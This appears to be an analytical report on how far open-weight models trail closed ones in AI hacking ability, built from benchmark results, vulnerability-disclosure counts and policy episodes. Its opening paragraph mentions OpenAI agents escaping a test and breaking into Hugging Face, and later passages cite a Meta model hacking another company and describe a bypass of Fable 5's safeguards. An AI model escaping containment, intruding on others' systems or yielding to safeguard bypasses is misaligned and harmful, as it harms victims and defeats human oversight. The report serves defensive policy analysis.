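OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about the release on 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement. He wrote that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" and linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Neither fact makes the prediction wrong, but the break-in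 shows that keeping weights closed doesn't prevent every kind of harm.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats such warnings as testable predictions. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he had seen little public evidence of change, and argued that even an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine". On 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. A month or two is a short test, since victims can take much longer to notice an intrusion. Developers also have no record of what their models do on an attacker's own machines. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence too, because defenders using closed models also find and report bugs.

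The security researcher Joshua Saxe objects to restrictions that hold back defenders but not attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that open weights remove the friction attackers used to face, and he expects a black market in hosted models and harnesses. Defenders, meanwhile, could not use Mythos. On that view, releasing a capable open-weight model strengthens the case for giving defenders wider access to closed models.

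A developer cannot take back weights it has published, which favours waiting when the risks are unclear, provided the wait denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Lambert thinks bans on open models are impossible to enforce, because another country would eventually train and publish an equivalent. Even so, if the leading open-weight developer withholds a model, it can delay attackers until another developer catches up. Z.ai had such a lead in August, but Moonshot did not in October, because DeepSeek had already published a model that did slightly better, according to Moonshot's own figures.

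## How quickly rival closed-model developers match each other

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and on 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. This comparison made GPT-5.5 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was, because AISI had tested a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners. No open-weight model came close until at least late August.

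### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The 2.8-point gap is within the margin of error. The two models' predecessors were well behind, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks with five attempts at each, which would mean 75 successes for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about six points. AISI's first report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, put Mythos Preview's score at 73%, which would have placed it ahead of GPT-5.5.

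Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. That difference is too small to show which model is better, since two models that each had a 25% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least one completion in about four out of five such comparisons. Neither model completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because both got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part.

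AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times and Cooling Tower not at all. If the models were equally capable, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large for Mythos Preview about one time in five on the first network and one time in ten on the second. The short tasks couldn't show which model was better because both scored near the maximum. On the six short tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours each, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, and so did GPT-5.5 once AISI lifted the token limit on one of them.

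The models differ more clearly in exploit development. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend on its security index, with a 90% confidence interval of one to five months, compared with seven months for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received. Mythos Preview was also well ahead in CAISI's ExploitBench results. So OpenAI matched the early version of Mythos Preview within 23 days but had not yet matched the later one at writing exploits.

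Twenty-three days is too short for OpenAI to have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, so the model must already have been close to finished. AISI, like Anthropic, attributes this hacking ability to general progress in AI models. The lag between two frontier developers therefore depends mainly on their release schedules, and much less on how long one takes to copy the other.

### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra

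Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, scored 78% on ExploitBench, up from 69% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5, its public counterpart, passes security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders that refuses fewer requests. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* relays OpenAI's CyberGym figures of 85.6% for the updated model and 83.8% for Mythos 5. These scores are weak evidence that the two models match, because CyberGym hardly distinguishes between strong models. The updated model also scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for ordinary GPT-5.5, but some of the gain may come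 from fewer refusals.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a more convincing match. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, describes the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. The security vendor Penligent gives OpenAI's scores as 73.5% for Sol and 74.2% for Mythos Preview. Other sources give Mythos Preview 69% or 57.2% on the same benchmark, so scores vary with the test setup by far more than the 0.7-point gap between the models. Z.ai's later table puts Sol slightly behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ahead on ExploitGym.

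Not everyone accepted that OpenAI had caught up. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi judged Sol substantially better than GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos. In OpenAI's own tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits but never produced a complete working attack by itself, whereas Mythos Preview had written a complete browser exploit. The two companies used different tests, so these results give reason to doubt that OpenAI had caught up but don't measure the gap.

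By September OpenAI was probably ahead. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities at first. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework, and Sol had not reached it. GPT-6 Astra later solved Zero Energy, the AISI network that Mythos 5 never completed. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so OpenAI's lead may have ended.

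It is harder to estimate how far Google and Meta lag. Epoch lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark at 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multistage attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, before closed models had begun to solve these scenarios, so its score is little evidence of how far behind Google was by the summer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an August BBC report that Meta had admitted one of its models hacked another company. The incident shows some ability, but not whether or when Meta matched Mythos Preview.

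| Leading model | Closed rival | Basis for the comparison | Time to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, early version (announced 7 April 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | AISI's expert tasks and The Last Ones | At most 23 days |
| Mythos Preview, April version (7 April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (26 June 2026, limited preview) | ExploitBench, from OpenAI | 80 days, or 2.6 months |
| Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) | GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated (22 June 2026) | CyberGym, from OpenAI by way of Machine Heart | 13 days, on a benchmark near its ceiling |
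| Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (26 June 2026, limited preview) | ExploitBench and ExploitGym, from Z.ai | 17 days |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark | CyScenarioBench, from Epoch AI | No match by these models |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Mythos 5 | Zero Energy, from AISI | No match; later Claude models might |

Open-weight models took longer from the same starting dates. The slowest match in the table took OpenAI little more than half the time Z.ai took to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview on only some measures. But all the quick matches are by OpenAI, over about three months, and several are based on its own figures, so they don't show that any well-funded closed developer would be as fast.

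### Why a closed rival need not end the head start

OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted versions only to defenders whose identity and work it had checked. Axios concluded from the GPT-5.5 results that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, which would be true if attackers could use the model without those restrictions.

The developer of a closed model can use several such barriers at once. OpenAI can pause GPT-5.6 mid-response if a classifier detects a possible violation, until a larger model has reviewed the conversation. After suspicious activity, OpenAI can also review other conversations on the same account, which helps it distinguish a persistent attacker from a researcher who asked one unusual question. Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.2 and by default keeps their data for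 30 days for safety monitoring.

What ends the head start is the first release that attackers can use without such barriers. If defenders get a capability on date t₀, and release i offers the same capability on date tᵢ, the window W is:

W = min (tᵢ − t₀), over all releases i that attackers can use freely

The window for Mythos Preview opened on 7 April (t₀). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't close it, because OpenAI released both with safeguards. If GLM-5.3 was capable enough to close it, the window lasted 4.7 months. Otherwise, it lasted 6.9 months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, the window would have lasted at most 23 days for the skills on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview.

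Models vary in how freely they help with security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved security researchers can use, completed 95.0%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. These models share much of their underlying ability, so most of the difference comes from what OpenAI allows each of them to do.

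Refusals alone would be a weak barrier even if each request had only a 1.5% chance of getting through. If retries were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 46 tries. However, the developer of a closed model can see those tries and close the account. Evaluators have also found weaknesses in the safeguards of closed models, so a guarded release can still fall into the "freely usable" group.

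A rival's arrival is dangerous mainly because the window depends on whichever developer protects its model worst, and each new company at the frontier might protect its model badly or have its weights stolen. Competition may also push developers to loosen their restrictions. The Decoder noted that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. However, AISI's scores measure what a model can do, not what its public version will do for an ordinary user.

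A rival can also make the head start more useful by giving more defenders access. In early May only Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview, and the White House had reportedly urged the company not to add more. Meanwhile, OpenAI was signing up federal agencies, state and local governments, and allied countries for its own programme. Many of these defenders would have had nothing comparable if Anthropic had kept its lead.

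### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the two models, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

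The government's letter gave no details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the cause was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The government was still right to worry about a bypass, even if its evidence was thin, because a broad one would have made a model of Mythos 5's strength freely usable from the day of its release, reducing W to zero.

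Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the order. The model drew wide attention that weekend, while officials were still debating what to do about the two Claude models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Uren argued that governments should spend less effort on export bans and more on securing their systems, because anyone would soon be able to run Mythos-level models on their own computer. GLM-5.2 was not yet at that level, since AISI placed it four to seven months behind the frontier. Its release ended defenders' head start only on what closed models had been able to do in the winter. Defenders still had a head start on Mythos 5's abilities, but the order kept them from using it.

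According to Riegler and colleagues, the government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Defenders had 148 days between the release of Mythos 5 and that of a comparable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the 18-day suspension took up about 12% of that time. Those who had alternatives lost less, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and OpenAI released an update of GPT-5.5-Cyber halfway through the suspension.

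OpenAI was also affected and, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company objected to making such a process permanent, partly because it keeps the best tools from defenders. Neither measure could delay an open-weight release in China.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Updating individual programs cannot fix them, so the remedy is to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies said the findings were not an immediate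 threat to the public. They did not publish their methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached such results within months of each other, which fits the pattern of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Anthropic had kept its discovery secret, OpenAI would still have found weaknesses of its own. Secrecy at one company therefore helps only until the next capable developer gets similar results. The companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so the time between their discoveries is unknown.

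They also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, a third developer with a similar model would probably find them too, because two independent searches rarely find the same weakness unless it is fairly easy to find. If they found different ones, there are probably more that neither company knows about. In either case, it is risky to assume that the knowledge will stay with two American companies, and they acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

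The companies coordinated. Both reported to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. Neither took credit by publishing first. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published attacks found with Mythos Preview on HAWK (a proposed digital signature scheme) and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that those attacks did not affect any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people now rely on, which makes withholding the methods easier to justify.

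Telling the public went less well. On 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography. Two days later the National Security Agency called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to work out how serious the threat was while cryptocurrencies plunged. Even after the joint statement, nobody had named the affected standards or said whether the findings weakened or broke them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the resulting speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

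An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI is also useful only while no one else has the same capability. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, and plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If someone publishes the weights of a model before then that can find the same weaknesses, its users will not need the methods the two companies withheld.

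## Vulnerabilities found in real software by open-weight and closed systems

If open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, they should also make each kind of discovery in real software some months later. The published discoveries are consistent with a delay of that size, but also with one half as long or twice as long, because the counts measure different things and the few fair tests are small.

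### The closed-model record

Closed models were finding real bugs before 2026. In late 2024, Google's Gemini-based agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown memory bug in SQLite, a database program that most phones and browsers contain. Mozilla also tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on risky parts of Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, those trials showed some promise but produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

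In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took twenty minutes to report its first memory bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine. While Anthropic's researchers were confirming and submitting it, the model produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Anthropic reported that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. Claude had already found more than 500 zero-days in other open-source software.

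Two months later Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150, after searching the code with an early version of Mythos Preview. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Anthropic notes in its May update on Project Glasswing that this is over ten times what Opus 4.6 had found. But Mozilla had changed its method as well as its model. Anthropic did the searching in February, and Mozilla then built its own harness, which ran many searches in parallel, each on a different file. Opus 4.6 was already finding many new bugs with that harness. Without a run of Opus 4.6 on the same scale, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the new model.

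*The zero-days are numbered* says Mozilla's engineers thought Mythos Preview was as capable as the best human researchers, and that they had seen no bug that an elite human couldn't have found.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high-severity or critical. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less severe bugs. Most of the 10,000 were in the partners' own software, and the partners had not published the details, so outsiders could not check the total. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy. His short post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), also calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but offers no test to support that.

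### The open-weight record

The largest open-weight count comes from Z.ai, which opened a public register of flaws on the day it announced GLM-5.3. By 18 August the register had 2,436 entries from 269 open-source projects, with 1,097 rated critical or high, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Axios reported that the entries include flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai had disclosed the details of only 53 entries.

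Z.ai credits its GLM models with the discoveries, but other organisations submitted most of them. The security company Clouditera supplied 1,364 entries, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities supplied another 537. Noze therefore regards the register as the output of a disclosure programme rather than of a model. Z.ai had also still not published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so a model that nobody outside the company could download may have found some of the flaws.

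Niels Provos, a security engineer, had committed the code containing the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Anthropic later showcased, and he wanted to know whether finding such bugs required Mythos Preview. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes his harness, in which one agent keeps a journal and decides what the others should investigate. Using Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1, the harness found an 18-year-old memory flaw in a widely used library and produced a test that confirmed the flaw.

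GLM-5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Claude Opus or Sonnet, but its lower price kept the cost close to Sonnet's $30. Although the open-weight model found the bug, Provos and a closed model did much of the triage. He used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw was because he considered it better at deep analysis. He ran GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's servers, and a much smaller model that he tried could not follow the procedure.

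Other open-weight discoveries, such as the browser flaws AgentFlow found and those in AISLE's tests, depended even more on the harness or on someone choosing which file to check.

### Why the counts are not comparable

Neither Anthropic's count of recorded flaws in open-source software nor its larger count of candidates can be fairly compared with Z.ai's total, so neither shows how far open-weight models lag. Anthropic's ledger had 2,736 entries in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). That was 12% more than Z.ai's register had in August. Anthropic also reported 26,153 candidates, more than ten times Z.ai's total, but these include every crash or suspicion that Claude produced before anyone had checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

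| Source of the count | Number | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 22 | Vulnerabilities, from 112 bug reports |
| Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | 271 | Security bugs that Mozilla fixed |
| Glasswing, to May 2026 | Over 10,000 | Flaws considered high or critical, mostly unpublished |
| Anthropic's open-source search, to November 2026 | 37,966 | Candidates, mostly unchecked |
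| The same search | 5,087 | Flaws reported to maintainers |
| Z.ai's register, August 2026 | 2,436 | Entries from several organisations, mostly unpublished |

Counts of CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities, can mislead because the number of bugs each one covers varies widely. Mozilla grouped 316 internally discovered bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. The security company VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, but that figure doesn't show how many bugs Claude found.

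Severity ratings also differ. Mozilla rates a bug high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and it causes a dangerous kind of memory error, even if nobody has shown that an attacker could exploit it. Among the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. If Z.ai's ratings were inflated to the same degree, its count of serious flaws would fall from 1,097 to about 615. Reports of Z.ai's ratings also conflict, since SiliconANGLE describes about half of the flaws as medium or higher.

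Duplicates inflate the number of findings, and only later checking reveals them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, or 4.4% of all findings. The true rate is probably much higher, because only findings with a ledger entry can be labeled duplicates. Among the 7,349 findings that had an entry, 23% were duplicates. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% "true positives" includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers can be stricter, and the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service were not vulnerabilities.

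Funding and human help also varied. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and had six security firms check its open-source discoveries, while Provos spent $30 to $150 per investigation and checked the results himself. A model with a larger budget and more reviewers will have a longer list of flaws even if it is no better at finding them.

### Reported flaws and fixed flaws

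Counting only the flaws that maintainers have fixed would remove most false alarms, but sources disagree on how many have been fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and that a further 4,866 had reached maintainers. On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of reported flaws by the first count and 12% by the second.

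The ledger may trail the dashboard only because a flaw's details appear in it after the disclosure period ends, whereas the dashboard's total includes a patch as soon as Anthropic learns of it. Between early September and November, the dashboard's total rose by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. Patrick Garrity, who did VulnCheck's counts, suspects instead that nobody at Anthropic checks the ledger carefully.

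VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the programme look worse than it is. Anthropic had not reported most of those candidates, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without appearing in the ledger. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it has an interest in showing that raw AI findings need expert sorting, just as Anthropic has an interest in large totals.

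The share of flaws that get fixed depends heavily on who owns the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox flaws before announcing them, with more than 100 people contributing code. Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteer maintainers were much slower, and some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws in May, and the share patched has since doubled by the dashboard's count. A low rate of fixes is therefore weak evidence of how good the model behind the reports was.

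### Tests on the same software

A fairer design gives each model the same code and checks its answers against flaws that people have already confirmed. Noah Lebovic did this with ten scenarios built on unpublished flaws. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, which was two months older, but lost to Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after GLM-5.1. That implies a lag of two months at most, well below the benchmark estimates. However, each scenario accounts for ten percentage points of a model's score, and the results don't show how GLM-5.1 compares with Mythos Preview.

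The security company Forescout took a less favourable view of open-weight models. Of the 50 models it tested in 2025, 55% failed basic vulnerability research, such as spotting an overflow like PhotoBox's in a short piece of code. All eight models it tested in 2026 passed, but only the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and the closed Opus 4.6 completed the harder of two exploit exercises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) mixes up the two rounds of testing.

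Those two models performed differently on real software. Forescout gave each model five attempts at finding a critical flaw in OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout used an old version with known flaws and removed some of the code containing the easier ones.

| Model | Weights | Attempts that found a critical flaw | Attempts that reported a false one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
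| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Closed | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 0 each | 5 each |

In one successful attempt, Opus 4.6 found a flaw that Forescout's specialists had missed and that was still present in the latest version. In the other successful attempts, including DeepSeek's, the models rediscovered a bug that had been public since 2023, which they might have remembered. The test shows that Opus 4.6 was ahead, but not that closed models in general were, since the other two closed models did no better than DeepSeek.

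Forescout used Claude, a closed model, to find at least three of its four new OpenNDS flaws, though it also warns that its research uncovered new vulnerabilities "with open models". Forescout sells a security product built on AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe attackers can find such flaws cheaply.

Semgrep tested access-control flaws, such as one that lets a hospital website show one patient's records to another. It scores models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

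F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In June GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 37% and newer Opus models at 28%. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) says this was a single run with different harnesses for the models. Semgrep's own product, which first lists the places where a request enters the application, scored 53% to 61% with closed models. Semgrep has a commercial interest in ranking its product first, though a list of places to check could plausibly help that much.

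The June result did not hold up. When Semgrep repeated the test in August, GLM-5.2 scored 26.8%, a fall of 12 points for an unchanged model. That is more than its June lead over either Claude setup. The percentages below come from Semgrep's August 2026 article on GLM-5.3:

| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 74.1 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
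| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 78.8 | 34.5 | 48.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 76.3 | 24.4 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 80.0 | 23.5 | 36.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 82.6 | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open, weights due two weeks later | 81.6 | 13.9 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 68.0 | 14.3 | 23.6 |

GLM-5.3, which ranked first on CyberGym, missed 86% of these flaws. Its skill at triggering memory bugs evidently does not carry over to finding missing permission checks. Opus 5 found four times as many flaws, so the best open-weight models were clearly behind the best closed models here, though they matched some Claude models from the spring.

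Opus 4.8 also scored unexpectedly low in a test by Hacktron, another company that sells AI security testing. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, tested eight models in the same harness on 15 flaws in Fider, a web application for collecting customer feedback. Fider's maintainers had fixed all 15 after the models' stated training cutoffs. GPT-5.5 found 11, DeepSeek V4 found 8, GLM-5.2 found 7 and Opus 4.8 found 6. Pedhapati and his colleagues suspect that Anthropic's safeguards held Opus back, or that it dismissed real flaws it had found. If the safeguards were the cause, tests like this one and Semgrep's make the lag look shorter than it is.

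Pedhapati and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are roughly three to six months behind but don't show a calculation. The test included only 15 flaws, so GPT-5.5's lead of three over DeepSeek is barely larger than its standard error of about 2.6. The clearest difference was on one critical flaw that let a stranger take over an account. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it, but both Claude models and every open-weight model missed it.

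### The lag implied by first discoveries

Another way to estimate the lag is to measure the time between a closed model first finding a certain kind of flaw and an open-weight model first doing the same. Provos made his discovery between 7 April, when GLM-5.1 was released according to TechBriefly, and 11 August, when APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) republished his account. For Kimi K3, the table uses the date when Moonshot published the weights.

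| Achievement | Closed models | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding old memory flaws in widely used software | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.1, April to August 2026 | 2 to 6 |
| The same, counting from Big Sleep | Late 2024 | GLM-5.1, April to August 2026 | About 17 to 21 |
| Finding thousands of flaws across many projects | Mythos Preview, April to May 2026 | Z.ai's GLM models, August 2026 | 3 to 4 |
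| Beating Opus 4.6's result in Lebovic's test | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | About 0; at most 2 behind Opus 4.6 itself |
| Scoring about 37% on access-control flaws | Opus 4.6 in February or Opus 4.7 in April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 6 |
| Finding hundreds of flaws in one browser release | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No published case | Over 7, if nobody has done it |

Excluding Big Sleep and the browser flaws, the estimated lag ranges from about zero to six months. This overlaps with the benchmark range of four to seven months but is generally lower. Most of the low estimates come from GLM-5.1, which may have been unusually good at this work or lucky in a ten-scenario test.

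The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "finding memory flaws in real software". One bug in SQLite and hundreds of bugs across open-source software both qualify, but closed models reached these two milestones more than a year apart. Provos's single discovery with GLM-5.1 is more like Big Sleep's SQLite bug than the hundreds that Claude had found by February. If Big Sleep is the comparison, the lag was about a year and a half. But far fewer people were searching with open-weight models in 2025, so an earlier open-weight model might have found such a bug if somebody had tried.

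Disclosure rules make the dates even less certain. Finders normally keep a flaw private for up to 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that is sooner. A three-month delay in publishing is nearly as long as the lag itself, and the delay may differ between open-weight and closed systems. For example, Z.ai announced a total while almost all its entries were still secret, whereas Provos waited until he had a confirmed case to describe.

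These dates probably overstate the lag for attackers. Companies that find flaws with closed models have good reasons to announce them, but criminals who find flaws with open-weight models have strong reasons to keep quiet. The first public discovery with an open-weight model may therefore come well after the first actual one.

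## What attackers need, as opposed to the best available capability

On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its security index, six to seven months behind closed models. Thirteen days later Epoch AI published an experiment in which the same model had built working attacks on six successive releases of Firefox. The two results are consistent because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the intended attack.

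### A threshold for each kind of attack

For each kind of attack a, let θₐ be the lowest capability at which a model makes the attack worth trying. Let O(t) be the capability of the best model whose weights are public on date t. Then:

tₐ = the first date on which O(t) ≥ θₐ

time remaining = tₐ − today, or zero if tₐ has passed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model scores 50, the best closed model scores 65, and both gain three points a month. The lag is then five months at every level of ability. The time left before open-weight models can help with a particular attack, such as phishing (writing deceptive messages that trick people into giving up their passwords), varies widely because it depends on the score that attack requires, not on the closed model's score.

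| Kind of attack | Threshold | Closed models reach it | Open-weight models reach it | Time remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing support | 20 | 15 months ago | 10 months ago | None |
| N-day exploitation | 56 | 3 months ago | In 2 months | 2 months |
| Browser zero-days | 80 | In 5 months | In 10 months | 10 months |

If open-weight developers suddenly halved their lag, their best model would score 57.5. The time until open-weight models are capable enough for N-day exploitation would drop from two months to zero, and for browser zero-days from ten months to seven and a half. Nothing would change for phishing, which attackers could already do.

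The model capability an attack requires is hard to pin down because it depends on the attacker and the target. An experienced attacker can finish an exploit that a model leaves half done, and so can use a less capable model than a beginner would need. A well-defended target requires a more capable model. Benchmark scores don't show how capable the model must be, so somebody has to try the attack under realistic conditions.

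### Epoch AI's experiment with unshipped Firefox fixes

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. An attacker who recognizes a security fix can attack users during the patch gap, before they receive the update.

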